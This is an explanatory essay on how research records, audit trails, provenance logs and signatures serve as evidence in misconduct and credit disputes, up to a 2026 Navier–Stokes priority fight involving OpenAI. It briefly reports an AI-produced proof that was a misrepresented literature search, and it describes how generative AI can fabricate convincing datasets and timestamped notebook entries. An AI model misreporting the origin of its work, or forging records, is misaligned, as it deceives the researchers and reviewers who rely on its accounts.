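The traditional rules for a paper notebook make later changes hard to hide. The researcher writes in ink in a bound book with numbered pages, so removing or adding a page leaves a trace. She dates each entry on the day she makes it. If she writes down a wrong number, she draws a single line through it, leaving it legible, and writes the right one beside it with her initials. She crosses through any blank space at the foot of the page so nobody can add a result there later.

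A colleague who took no part in the work then reads, signs and dates the page, and can later testify that it existed on that day. Witnesses seldom watch the experiment, however, so a researcher can still get a signature for invented measurements.

Patent law gave American scientists a strong reason to follow these rules. Until 2013, the United States generally awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if a rival applied earlier. Courts required independent corroboration of the date of invention, so an inventor could not prove it with only her own testimony or a notebook that nobody else had seen.

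Gordon Gould, a graduate student at Columbia University, worked out a design for a laser in November 1957. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gordon Gould, 85; Physicist Finally Got His Due for the Laser*, he filled nine notebook pages with calculations and took them to a neighbourhood candy store to have a notary certify them. The Science History Institute's podcast *Distillations* says the notebook carried a statement that he had written it on or before 13 November.

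Two other physicists, Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes, applied for a laser patent on 30 July 1958. Gould applied on 6 April 1959. According to the appeal court's opinion in *Gould v. Schawlow*, published by OpenJurist, Gould had to prove that he had conceived the invention before his rivals applied and had worked on it with reasonable diligence from just before that date until his own application. The patent board found that he had proved neither, and the court ruled against him in 1966. His notarised pages could at best show what he had written by November 1957, so they could not show what he did in the autumn of 1958. Gould later obtained other laser patents, which earned him more than $30 million in royalties.

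For patent applications filed since 16 March 2013, the United States has generally given priority to the first inventor to file. Notebooks therefore matter less in patent law, though they can still help show who contributed to an invention, or that a rival who filed first took the idea from someone else. They matter as much as ever when someone accuses a scientist of making up results.

### The Imanishi-Kari case

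The most detailed public test of notebook forensics began with a 1986 paper in the journal *Cell*. Thereza Imanishi-Kari, an immunologist then at MIT, wrote it with the Nobel laureate David Baltimore and four others. They inserted an antibody gene from one strain of mouse into another and reported that the recipients' own genes then produced surprisingly many antibodies resembling the one from the inserted gene.

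In May 1986 Margot O'Toole, a junior researcher in Imanishi-Kari's laboratory, read a notebook that a departing colleague had left for her. She thought seventeen of its pages conflicted with the paper. Scientists at Tufts University and MIT, and then a panel for the National Institutes of Health, looked into her concerns and found errors but no misconduct. A congressional subcommittee began hearings on the dispute in April 1988 and asked the US Secret Service to examine some of the notebooks. The agency's document examiners were used to working with currency, identity papers and credit cards.

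*Departmental Appeals Board Rules on Misconduct Case* (1996), a notice from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), reports that the department's Office of Research Integrity (ORI) charged Imanishi-Kari in October 1994 with intentionally fabricating and falsifying data. ORI also proposed barring her from federal research money for ten years.

Imanishi-Kari appealed, and a panel of two members of the Departmental Appeals Board and one independent scientist held a six-week hearing. The panel had more than 70 original notebooks to examine. Its decision, *Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582* (1996), explains that the case depended on whether the data in one of them, called I-1, were authentic. ORI accepted that those data would support the paper if they were real.

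### What the Secret Service inferred

I-1 was a binder of loose pages. Many held counter tapes, the paper strips on which a machine prints the radioactivity it measures in a series of samples. The examiners questioned when the machines had printed some of the tapes and when Imanishi-Kari had written the pages, though nobody disputed that the tapes came from real machines.

| Finding | The examiners' inference | The panel's objection |
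|---|---|---|
| Greenish tapes appeared on pages dated 1985, but other researchers' notebooks had none dated after January 1984 | The tapes came from older experiments | Many tapes and notebooks no longer existed, and a leftover roll could have stayed in use |
| The printer ink on the green tapes matched older tapes but not others from 1985 | The tapes came from older experiments | Staff swapped printers and ribbons without keeping records |
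| Pages dated 1984 had the same kinds of pad paper and pen ink as pages from 1986 | She wrote both sets at about the same time | Laboratories buy pads and pens in bulk, and no test could identify a particular pad or pen |
| Writing on a page dated 1986 had left dents in a page dated 1984 | She wrote the 1986 page first | She could have stacked loose pages while writing |

The most damaging evidence seemed to be the faint grooves that a pen presses into the sheets below, which an electrostatic device can make visible. If the grooves line up with the edges of the lower sheet, both sheets may still have been on the pad when someone wrote on the upper one. The examiners concluded that the upper page was written first, so a lower page with an earlier date had to be misdated. But loose sheets can also line up if someone straightens the pile. And if a writer folds a blank sheet back over a page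 she has already filled and writes on it, the grooves will make the older page look like the newer one.

The examiners admitted that none of their tests proved much alone but argued that the results were convincing together. The panel answered that a series of insignificant tests does not necessarily add up to a significant one.

Whether weak findings add up depends on whether they are independent. Suppose matching paper, matching ink and dents in the pages are each three times as likely if a researcher fabricated her pages as if she did not. If the findings were independent, together they would multiply the odds of fabrication by 27. But if she wrote up several old experiments in one afternoon, that alone could explain all three. They would then count for little more than one finding, and even that would be weak evidence because it has an innocent explanation.

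### How Imanishi-Kari kept her records

Imanishi-Kari kept counter tapes loose in her office or in folders, often for months, and pasted them onto pages when she needed them for a paper or could no longer stand the mess. Many of her dates were estimates. She assembled the binder I-1 only in 1988, on a lawyer's advice, after Congress had demanded her data. While doing so, she took apart a spiral notebook and distributed its pages among the others. The examiners had understood that I-1 was a chronological record, written as the experiments took place.

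A page she wrote in 1986 could therefore be an honest record of an experiment from 1984. Her colleagues confirmed that she worked this way. Baltimore recalled that printouts lay yellowing on her window sill and that she could find any result as quickly as if she had a notebook in front of her.

The Secret Service had compared I-1 with notebooks by other MIT researchers, first 26 and eventually about 60. Some were bound and orderly, while others were folders of loose paper with a few scribbled notes. The panel concluded that these notebooks did not establish a normal way of keeping records from which I-1 could deviate.

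The examiners had also avoided learning about the science to stay objective. As a result, they found the many cut-up tapes odd, although Imanishi-Kari had cut them to line up results from different tests of the same samples.

The science also mattered for judging motive. ORI accused her of hiding the failures of BET-1, a substance meant to recognise only antibodies from the inserted gene. When BET-1 failed, it made the animals' own antibodies look like products of the inserted gene. This would have lowered the count of the animals' own antibodies, and the paper rested on that count being surprisingly high, so she had nothing to gain from exaggerating how well BET-1 worked.

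Several other things made fabrication seem unlikely. Most of the questioned data never appeared in the paper, and many of the results were strange or contradicted one another. One of ORI's own experts had testified that people who fake experiments usually produce data that are too accurate. Imanishi-Kari had also hired O'Toole to extend the work and let her use a notebook containing much of the problematic data.

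The panel cleared Imanishi-Kari of all 19 counts, as Ehrlich recalled in *Imanishi-Kari's Appeal*, a letter about the decision. Tufts then made her an associate professor. Goodman reports in *Multiple Investigations* that people involved in the case called for an overhaul of the system for handling misconduct charges.

The panel had to decide whether misconduct was more likely than not. It did not certify every page as authentic, and it acknowledged that no hearing could completely rule out improper action. It also criticised her careless record-keeping and called the paper "rife with errors of all sorts". Still, the case is a strong warning against reading disorder as fraud. Examiners need to know how a researcher normally works before they can call a page abnormal. Even the Secret Service's records of its ink tests were incomplete, with many of the original test plates broken or faded.

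Imanishi-Kari's untidy records still did her a lot of harm. Dated and witnessed pages would have resolved most of the questions about when she wrote them, and she might have avoided years of suspicion.

### Electronic notebooks

An electronic laboratory notebook stamps each entry with the time it reaches the server. It also keeps an audit trail, a log of who created, changed or deleted each record and when. Suppose the biologist records the height of a seedling that she treated with the fungus, and later changes it:

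| Time | User | Action | Old value | New value | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May, 10:12 | Biologist | Create | – | 14.1 cm | – |
| 4 May, 10:15 | Biologist | Change | 14.1 cm | 11.4 cm | Misread ruler |
| 9 June, 16:40 | Biologist | Change | 11.4 cm | 9.4 cm | Typing error |

The notebook page now shows only 9.4 cm. The audit trail shows that she made the second correction five weeks after measuring the plant, and that it favours her claim that the fungus slows growth. She may have found a real mistake. An investigator could ask how she found the error, and whether she checked the untreated seedlings as carefully.

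The log can identify a researcher only if she has her own account and keeps the password to herself. Most systems also give people different permissions. A student may enter data, a supervisor may sign and lock a page, and an administrator may manage the accounts.

The main American standard for such systems is 21 CFR Part 11, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in 1997. It covers records that other FDA rules require, such as a drug maker's test results, so it does not apply to most university notebooks. Companies must restrict access to their systems, keep secure, time-stamped audit trails, and check that the systems work reliably. A change must not obscure the earlier entry. Each electronic signature must belong to one person and show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as approval.

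An administrator may still be able to switch off the audit trail, reset the clock or edit the database behind it. In 2018 guidance, the FDA recommended giving these powers to people who are not responsible for the records' content. This is hard to arrange in a small laboratory whose head also runs the software. Sending a hash of each day's log to a timestamping service would make later changes to it detectable.

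FDA inspectors have repeatedly found drug laboratories where staff had switched off audit trails, shared passwords or deleted unwanted results. At Able Laboratories, a maker of generic drugs in New Jersey, they found in 2005 that staff had rerun and reprocessed failing tests until the products passed. The electronic records would have exposed the practice, but the company's quality department had not been reviewing them. Able recalled all its products that year.

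An audit trail cannot show whether the first entry was true. If a biologist invents a plant height of 9.4 cm, the log will show one entry, made on time and never corrected. It will look cleaner than the log of an honest colleague who misread a ruler and then corrected the entry. A laboratory can reduce this risk by connecting instruments directly to the notebook so that nobody types in the readings, although someone could still weigh the wrong plant.

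### Asking authors for raw data

Journals rarely see notebooks, but an editor can ask for the data behind a figure. In *No raw data, no science*, Miyakawa (2020) described doing this as editor-in-chief of *Molecular Brain*. Of the 180 manuscripts he handled between 2017 and September 2019, he returned 41 before review and asked for raw data, such as complete gel images and the measurements for each sample.

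Of the 41 manuscripts, 21 were withdrawn without any data being sent. The other 20 were resubmitted, and the editor rejected 19 because their data were inadequate. Nine had only partial data or none, and in seven the data did not match the results. He also found duplicated or improperly cut-and-pasted images in two. The remaining manuscript went to reviewers, and the journal accepted it.

Miyakawa asked for data when the results looked "too beautiful to be true", so these numbers do not describe neuroscience as a whole. He also asked authors to report exact p-values and correct for multiple statistical tests, and some may have withdrawn because they preferred a less demanding journal. The seven mismatches are more informative than the withdrawals, although he accepts that the mismatches could also be careless mistakes.

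Other journals later published 14 of the 40 manuscripts that Miyakawa rejected or that authors withdrew. Twelve of these appeared in journals whose policies required or recommended sharing data with readers on request, so he asked their authors for the data. Ten did not reply, one declined, and one sent data for a single sample per condition when there should have been six.

Authors often fail to provide their data after publication, even when nobody suspects them of anything. In 2022, Mirko Gabelica, Ružica Bojčić and Livia Puljak reported on 1,792 papers in BioMed Central journals whose authors had said they were willing to share their data. When the researchers asked for the data, only 7% of the authors provided them.

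A refusal is therefore weak evidence of fabrication. Even if every fabricator refuses, and 93% of honest authors do too, a refusal multiplies the odds of fabrication by only 1.08. A request before publication should be more informative, since honest authors who want their paper accepted have good reason to comply.

Miyakawa also asked researchers on Twitter how many such manuscripts they thought were fabricated. From their answers, he speculated that more than a quarter of all 180 might involve fabricated data. He described this estimate as rough, and it is based only on the respondents' suspicions. Whatever the true figure, promises to share data later had proved unreliable, so from March 2020 *Molecular Brain* required authors, with some exceptions, to deposit their data before publication.

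### Missing and destroyed records

An editor can reject a paper for lack of data, but an institution that accuses someone of misconduct has to prove it. 42 CFR Part 93 governs these cases when the research is funded by the US Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for findings of research misconduct* (2013) contains the wording in force from 2005. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, contains the current wording, which is much narrower.

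Suppose the biologist has such funding and cannot produce her seedling measurements. The two versions would treat her as follows:

| What happened | Under the 2005 wording | Under the current wording |
|---|---|---|
| She deliberately deleted the files after learning of the allegation | Evidence of misconduct, if this seriously departed from accepted practice | Evidence of misconduct |
| She says she has the files but refuses to hand them over | Evidence of misconduct, on the same condition | Evidence of misconduct |
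| She deliberately deleted the files before anyone accused her | Evidence of misconduct, on the same condition | Not listed |
| She recklessly failed to keep the files | Evidence of misconduct, on the same condition | Not listed |
| A flood destroyed her notebook | Not evidence of misconduct | Not listed |

In all these cases, the institution still has to show that misconduct was more likely than not, and the missing records are only part of the evidence.

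HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), which introduced the revised rule, explains that institutions may still draw an adverse inference from gaps in the records in situations the rule does not list, if appropriate. HHS had proposed dropping the whole section on evidence but restored parts of it after many commenters objected. Institutions must apply the new rule to allegations they receive from 1 January 2026. For earlier allegations, the 2005 rule applies unless the institution and the accused researcher both choose the new one in writing.

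The narrower wording protects honest researchers who kept poor records or cleared out old files. It may also help a fabricator who never had raw data, if she does not claim to have them.

Whenever possible, an institution must secure the records before or when it tells a researcher about the allegation, so that she has less chance to alter them. The Office of Research Integrity advises taking the original data files with their metadata (embedded details such as dates and instrument settings), not just screenshots. Ideally, a reviewer should be able to trace a disputed figure to its source data and see how the researcher made it. The institution must keep the evidence for at least seven years after the case ends, unless the office advises otherwise or the institution transfers the evidence to the department.

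### When a model can invent the records

Requiring raw data deters fraud partly because raw data take work to invent. An average is easy to make up, but a convincing set of several hundred measurements has to vary as real plants or patients do. Generative AI removes much of the work of inventing such a set.

In 2023, Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare had GPT-4 create data for an imaginary trial that favoured one type of corneal transplant over another. Two specialists examined the data at the request of the journal *Nature* and found signs of fabrication. Many participants' names did not fit their recorded sex, measurements from before and after surgery were unrelated, and a suspicious number of ages ended in 7 or 8. Models have improved greatly since then, and a forger could also ask one to run the same checks and fix any problems before submitting the data.

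Suppose an editor requests the raw data behind 100 suspicious manuscripts, half of them fabricated. If 45 honest authors and 5 fabricators send data that match their results, 90% of the matching datasets are genuine. If AI lets 40 fabricators send matching data, the share falls to 53%. The request still catches some fabricators, but matching data are now little evidence of an author's honesty.

A cheat who reuses a real photograph of a gel leaves a duplicate that someone can find, as in two of the manuscripts Miyakawa received, but a newly generated image has no original to match it to. AI models can also write six weeks of plausible notebook entries, and an agent could enter them day by day so that every timestamp is genuine.

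Generated records also weaken some of the reasoning that helped Imanishi-Kari. The panel doubted that a forger would bother to create odd results that did not support her paper. Such results now take almost no effort to produce, so a forger may include a failed control and a corrected date because they look honest. Questioning beautiful data, as Miyakawa does, would not expose such a forgery either. The panel's reasoning remains sound for records that can be reliably dated to before generative tools existed.

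Forging records that other people hold is still difficult. The biologist can generate seedling heights, but she would struggle to forge the seed supplier's invoice, the logs of a shared growth chamber or the results from an outside laboratory that analysed her soil. The Office of Research Integrity lists shared equipment and orders to outside facilities among the records that investigators may need. Physical material is even harder to fake, and if she kept the dried seedlings, somebody else can measure them.

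An investigator can also ask a researcher to repeat the work in front of a witness. Imanishi-Kari offered to let anyone with doubts spend time in her laboratory while the experiments were rerun. As far as the Departmental Appeals Board knew, nobody accepted. A repeat might not have settled the matter, because BET-1 worked better in some batches than in others, so an honestly reported experiment could have failed the second time.

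## Provenance trails in computational and AI-run research

Genuine raw data can still end up in a misleading figure, because someone has to clean, analyse and graph the measurements. A provenance trail records these steps, so a reader who doubts a bar in the graph can trace it back to the measurements of individual seedlings.

### From a figure back to a camera

In the biologist's Figure 2, the treated seedlings average 9.8 cm and the untreated ones 12.1 cm. She could describe how she made the figure in PROV, a vocabulary that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013. In PROV, an entity is a thing, such as a file. An activity is something that happened, such as running a program. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for it. Her trail might look like this:

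| Item | Type | Entry in the trail |
|---|---|---|
| Figure 2 | Entity | Generated by the plotting run |
| Plotting run, 12 June | Activity | Used the clean data file and version 7d2c of the script; associated with the biologist |
| Clean data file | Entity | Derived from the raw data file by a cleaning run that removed three plants |
| Raw data file | Entity | Generated by the measuring session |
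| Measuring session, 4 June | Activity | Used camera 0418; associated with the research assistant |
| Research assistant | Agent | Acted on behalf of the biologist |

A reader who checks the third row by comparing the two data files might find that all three missing plants were untreated and only 3 cm tall. If 37 untreated plants remain, restoring the three lowers the untreated average to 11.4 cm and narrows the gap between the groups from 2.3 cm to 1.6 cm. The reader can then ask the biologist why the plants were excluded. There may have been a good reason, such as mould.

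Files easily get separated from their descriptions. RO-Crate, a format that a community of researchers has developed since 2019, keeps them together in an ordinary folder. It adds a machine-readable file that lists the folder's contents, the people and software involved, and the links between them.

PROV and RO-Crate standardise how researchers describe a trail, but they don't check that the description is true. If the assistant used a ruler but entered the camera's number, the package would still be valid. Software that records each step as it runs avoids such honest mistakes, although whoever controls the computer can still change the record. Rerunning the script is a better test, because it shows whether the figure follows from the data. It can't show where the raw data file came from. Checking that requires the laboratory notebook and the instrument.

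### Version control

The code 7d2c identifies a version of the script in Git, the most widely used version control system. Each time the biologist saves a version, called a commit, Git stores the project's files with her name, the date and the hash of the previous commit. The commits therefore form a chain, like Condrey's checkpoints, and a colleague with an earlier copy would notice if she changed an old commit.

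The names and dates are much less reliable. Git takes the date from the user's computer and lets the user change it, so someone could fabricate six weeks of history in an evening. A hosting service such as GitHub records when the files reached its server, but the date it normally displays beside a commit is the one the user supplied. Researchers also often merge dozens of messy commits into one before they publish, so a short, clean history is normal and may hide many failed attempts.

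### Preregistration

A researcher preregisters a study by submitting her hypothesis and planned analysis to a registry, such as the Open Science Framework, before she collects data. The registry sets the date, so she cannot backdate the plan. But she could run the experiment first and register a plan that fits the result.

Some journals offer registered reports, in which they review a study's plan and agree to publish the study whatever the results. This makes it riskier to register a plan after running the experiment, because reviewers often ask for changes that can't be made to a finished experiment.

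Some evidence suggests that fixing a study's plan in advance affects its results. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the trials published before 2000, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Trials changed in other ways over the same period, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

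A registered plan also lets critics check a paper's account of how the research was done. In 2023, John Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that new findings in social science replicated well when researchers followed rigorous practices, including preregistration. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer compared the paper with its registered documents and could not find a plan for the central analysis. The journal retracted the paper in 2024.

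Commits and registrations don't reveal runs that the researcher left out, so a false positive can have a flawless provenance trail. If a biologist tests a fungus that has no effect, using 20 independent analyses that each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

### The order of calculations in a spreadsheet

People can tidy the records they know about. Some of the most informative traces are ones that software kept without their noticing.

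A 2012 paper by Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino and two others reported that people cheat less when they sign a promise of honesty at the top of a form rather than the bottom. The journal retracted it in 2021 because of fabricated data in one experiment. In June 2023, Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson, who write the blog Data Colada, published an analysis of another experiment in the paper, which Gino, a Harvard Business School professor, had run.

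The spreadsheet listed 101 participants by experimental group and then by number, except for eight rows that were out of order. The data in those eight rows strongly supported the paper's hypothesis.

An Excel file is a bundle of smaller files. One of them, called calcChain, lists the cells with formulas in the order Excel calculates them, which usually starts out as the order someone entered them. Moving a row changes its address in the list but may leave it in the same position. Suppose someone enters formulas in rows 2 to 6 and then moves row 3 to the bottom. The list would now read 2, 6, 3, 4, 5, and the position of the 6 shows where the row used to be.

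In Gino's file, the list suggested that several of the out-of-order rows had once been in a different experimental group. The bloggers inferred that someone had moved participants between groups to produce the result. The list can't show who moved a row or when. People also move rows to correct mistakes, but honest corrections shouldn't so consistently favor the hypothesis.

Gino denied falsifying data. She told Harvard's investigators that she or her assistants might have made honest errors, or that someone else might have tampered with the files. The investigators had better evidence than the bloggers, including an earlier version of the dataset, which a forensic firm compared with the published one. They rejected both explanations and concluded that she had committed misconduct in four papers.

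Gino sued Harvard and the three bloggers for $25 million. A judge dismissed the defamation claims in September 2024 but let part of her contract claim against Harvard continue. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025 and countersued that August, alleging that she had submitted a falsified dataset to clear her name. She maintains that she is innocent.

This kind of forensics works best on people who don't know the trace exists. Anyone who has read the Data Colada post can remove the old list by copying the numbers into a new file. Honest researchers also routinely remove it when they share data as plain text, so a missing list is no reason for suspicion.

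### Logs of AI research

Software can record much more of the research process when an AI system does the research. A language model takes in and produces text. When it works as an agent, it also makes tool calls, which are requests to run a program, open a file or search for a paper. Software can save all of these in full, whereas a mathematician who has an idea on a walk leaves no record of how it arose.

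A complete log isn't necessarily trustworthy. A user can delete the failed runs from her own copy. Outsiders can't normally see the AI company's copy, and the company may have an interest in the result. A sceptic also can't check a log by repeating the prompt, because a model usually gives a different answer each time.

Researchers can lock part of the record in advance. Early in 2026, 11 mathematicians tested AI systems on problems from their own research. According to Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*, they uploaded encrypted proofs beforehand, to be decrypted on 13 February. This prevented the models from reading the proofs and the mathematicians from changing them after seeing the models' attempts. The article also reports that one recent proof from the company Axiom Math turned out to be a misrepresented literature search result. A log of the system's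 searches could reveal this kind of misrepresentation, which checking the proof's text would not.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026, a dispute over credit for one of the most famous results in mathematics depended on records of this kind. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. A Millennium Prize Problem, worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in finite time. The official problem allows an answer in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A related, easier problem concerns the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity.

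Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on these questions with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI then announced that its own system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge find blowup in the Euler equations with a smooth force | Buckmaster |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model | OpenAI |
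| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours that two Millennium problems have been solved, and sets its model to work on the open ones | OpenAI |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents find blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations with a smooth force | OpenAI |
| 6 September | Buckmaster and OpenAI staff talk privately | Both |
| 8 September | Both sides publish, about 12 hours apart | Public record |

Buckmaster has two reasons for his suspicion, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). He and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. They were also using an approach with a smooth force that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed and that, he says, almost nobody else was pursuing. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on their sessions and didn't get an answer. But he says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used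 the data and isn't accusing anyone.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) confirms that rumours prompted the effort, and that the company later realised they were about Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. Separate groups of agents received the versions of the problem with and without a force. OpenAI also says that the proofs differ significantly, and that its Euler result, unlike the pair's, needs no outside force. It acknowledges that the pair solved the forced Euler problem first.

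The sides also disagree about the private talks. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship. In TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck replies that he never asked for Alpöge to be removed from the pair's own work. The two sides had discussed having Buckmaster rewrite OpenAI's proof, and Bubeck says he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of that proof. No public recording settles the matter. Bubeck accepts that a screenshot of his first message to Alpöge is genuine. In it, he offered the pair all the academic credit and described the proof as having needed "very little human input".

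That description seems to overstate the machine's role, judging by OpenAI's own account. Staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. Bubeck says nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so the humans may have contributed little mathematics, but they still made choices that a full log would record.

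### Two denials about training

OpenAI has made two easily confused statements about training. On 8 September it wrote that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. The next day it told the *New York Times* that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months to have influenced the system, including through training. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes both.

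The second statement is firmer but covers less. It covers the breakthrough of 15 August, which matters most. Taken literally, it doesn't cover prompts from earlier in the project, which had lasted almost a year according to Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI. It also doesn't mention anything Alpöge entered.

Whether OpenAI was allowed to train on the drafts depends on the type of account. According to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), the company may train on content from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but excludes business accounts by default. Live Science could not establish which type Buckmaster had.

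The shared approach is only weak evidence of copying. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their ideas, OpenAI's paper discusses their work, and OpenAI's agents could search a stored copy of the internet. A system that had never encountered the pair's drafts could have found the same approach in that copy. An unusual mistake or private notation that appeared in both the drafts and OpenAI's logs would be much stronger evidence.

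### Who holds the records

OpenAI has published a write-up, a paper and a version of the proof that a computer can check. Most of the records that bear on its origin are still private:

| Record | Who holds it | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pair's drafts and chats with models | The pair, and perhaps the AI companies | When they had each idea | Whether anyone else used it |
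| Prompts and logs of OpenAI's agents | OpenAI | What staff told the agents, what the agents read, and when they took up the forced problem | What the model had learned in training |
| Training data and account settings | OpenAI | Whether the drafts were eligible for training and included in it | How much they helped, if included |
| Logs of staff access to user data | OpenAI | Whether an employee opened the pair's sessions | What staff heard by word of mouth |
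| Messages about the rumours | Staff at several organisations | How much OpenAI knew on 1 September | Anything people said aloud |

These records could more easily disprove the claim against OpenAI than prove it. If an outside examiner searched the complete training data and found none of the drafts, that would show the model could not have learned from them directly. Finding the drafts would be much weaker evidence, because the model might have solved the problem without them. The direct test would be to retrain the model without the drafts and repeat its search for a solution, but this would be enormously expensive and the result could vary by chance.

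The rumour is a separate concern, because learning that somebody has solved a problem justifies spending far more on the search for a solution. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledges that this is why the company tried. If the rumour also included the use of a smooth force, it revealed a good part of the strategy without anyone opening a file. Reliably dated prompts from OpenAI would show whether staff steered the agents towards the forced versions from the start.

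OpenAI says it offered to let the pair see its prompts. Buckmaster wants an independent investigation, which would be more convincing than prompts OpenAI chose itself. The investigators would need software because the Navier–Stokes agents produced about 130 billion tokens, or word fragments, which would take a person roughly 700 years to read day and night.

Another mathematician, Andreas Thom of TU Dresden, has raised a similar complaint, asking whether his private ChatGPT sessions had contributed to a result in group theory that OpenAI announced in August. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* reports that he considers the company's answer misleading and that OpenAI had not publicly addressed his posts. Two complaints don't establish a pattern, but resolving them would require the same kinds of records.

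### Why a correct proof leaves credit open

Both sides checked proofs with Lean, a programming language in which a small core program verifies that every step follows from earlier ones and from accepted axioms. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the intended problem. Once they have, the theorem's truth doesn't depend on who wrote the file.

Nobody can tell from the biologist's paper alone that the fungus slows growth, so readers need her data and records to decide whether it does. Mathematicians can decide whether a result is true without process evidence, but they need it to decide who deserves credit.

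In an online discussion among Lean users (Chow and Tao, 2025), Timothy Chow argued that the origin of a properly vetted argument is irrelevant. Terence Tao replied that human mathematicians produce more than the final text when they work on a proof. Chow's point holds for correctness, but a hiring committee or prize jury has to decide whose idea the proof was.

In *No. 025*, a newsletter on AI in science, Torres (2026) quotes the mathematician Olga Holtz, who wrote that Lean "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit". Torres also cites Lance Fortnow's observation that mathematicians now use Lean proofs as a kind of timestamp in priority disputes. The date comes from publishing the file, since the proof's validity does not depend on when it was written. Buckmaster and Alpöge could have obtained earlier dates by timestamping hashes of their drafts, though this would not have shown whether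 OpenAI found its proof independently.

The mathematician Terence Tao wrote on Mastodon that even a rumour can now set off a huge AI effort to solve a problem before the original researchers finish, according to Live Science. He fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas. Timestamps would let them keep their ideas private and still claim credit, but wouldn't make research more open.

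### Rules on disclosing AI use

Journals largely agree that a model cannot be an author. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, reasons that a model can't take responsibility for the work or declare conflicts of interest. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, discusses a paper that avoids this restriction by naming OpenAI, the organisation, as its author. The blog argues that such a paper should list everyone who worked on the model and name a person who can answer for it.

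Rules on disclosure vary more. These were some of the main ones by late 2025:

| Publisher or venue | What authors should disclose | Prompts or logs |
|---|---|---|
| *Science* and its sister journals | AI use in the research or the writing | The full prompt, with the tool and its version |
| International Committee of Medical Journal Editors | AI help with writing, analysis or figures | No general requirement |
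| *Nature* and its sister journals | Use of language models, except for copy-editing | No general requirement |
| ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference | Any use of a language model | No |
| arXiv, the preprint server | Significant use of text-generating tools | No |
| Agents4Science 2025, a conference for papers written mainly by AI | How much AI contributed at each stage | A checklist, not a log |

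The rule at *Science* goes furthest, but it suits a single prompt better than a project with thousands. Prompts printed in a methods section are also self-reported, so an editor can't verify them without a copy from the AI company, and readers don't see the prompts that failed.

Few authors seem to disclose their use of AI. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu reported in 2025 that about 70% of the 5,114 journals they studied had adopted a policy on AI. They also searched the full text of roughly 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or 0.1%, explicitly disclosed using it. Some authors had no AI use to report and others used it in ways their journal exempts, but the figure is still very hard to reconcile with the estimate that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024 contained text from an AI model.

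Mathematicians are pressing for fuller records. Peter Woit's blog post *A Modest Proposal* reports that a group formed to advise OpenAI has called for companies to release details of how their systems reach results. The group also wants companies to stop using unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test, to solve mathematics problems.

Competitions can impose stricter terms because entrants agree to them beforehand. Torres describes a 40-hour mathematics contest at Caltech, planned for the end of October 2026 and sponsored by Anthropic and OpenAI. Teams must publish their entire process, including failed attempts, and defend their findings before judges, who assess whether the teams understand what they found.

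## Signing and watermarking of text

Signing and watermarking apply to the finished text, so neither requires anyone to record how it was written. An author or her institution holds the secret key for a signature, while an AI company holds the key for a watermark.

### How software signs and checks a paper

Small numbers are enough to show how RSA, one of the most widely used signing methods, works. Suppose the hash of the biologist's paper is 4. Her public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and her private key is 7. To sign, her software raises the hash to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

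4⁷ = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16

The signature is therefore 16. The journal raises it to the power of 3, divides by 33 and again keeps the remainder:

16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4

The result matches the paper's hash, so the signature is valid. If someone alters the paper and its hash becomes 5, the calculation still gives 4, so the check fails. A forger who factors 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private key. Real keys use a number more than 600 digits long, and nobody has publicly factored an RSA number of that size.

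A PDF can contain both the signature and the signer's certificate. The journal's software checks the signature and confirms that a trusted organisation issued the certificate, that it had not expired and that the issuer had not withdrawn it. A co-author can add a second signature at the end of the file without invalidating the first.

### Lost, lent and stolen keys

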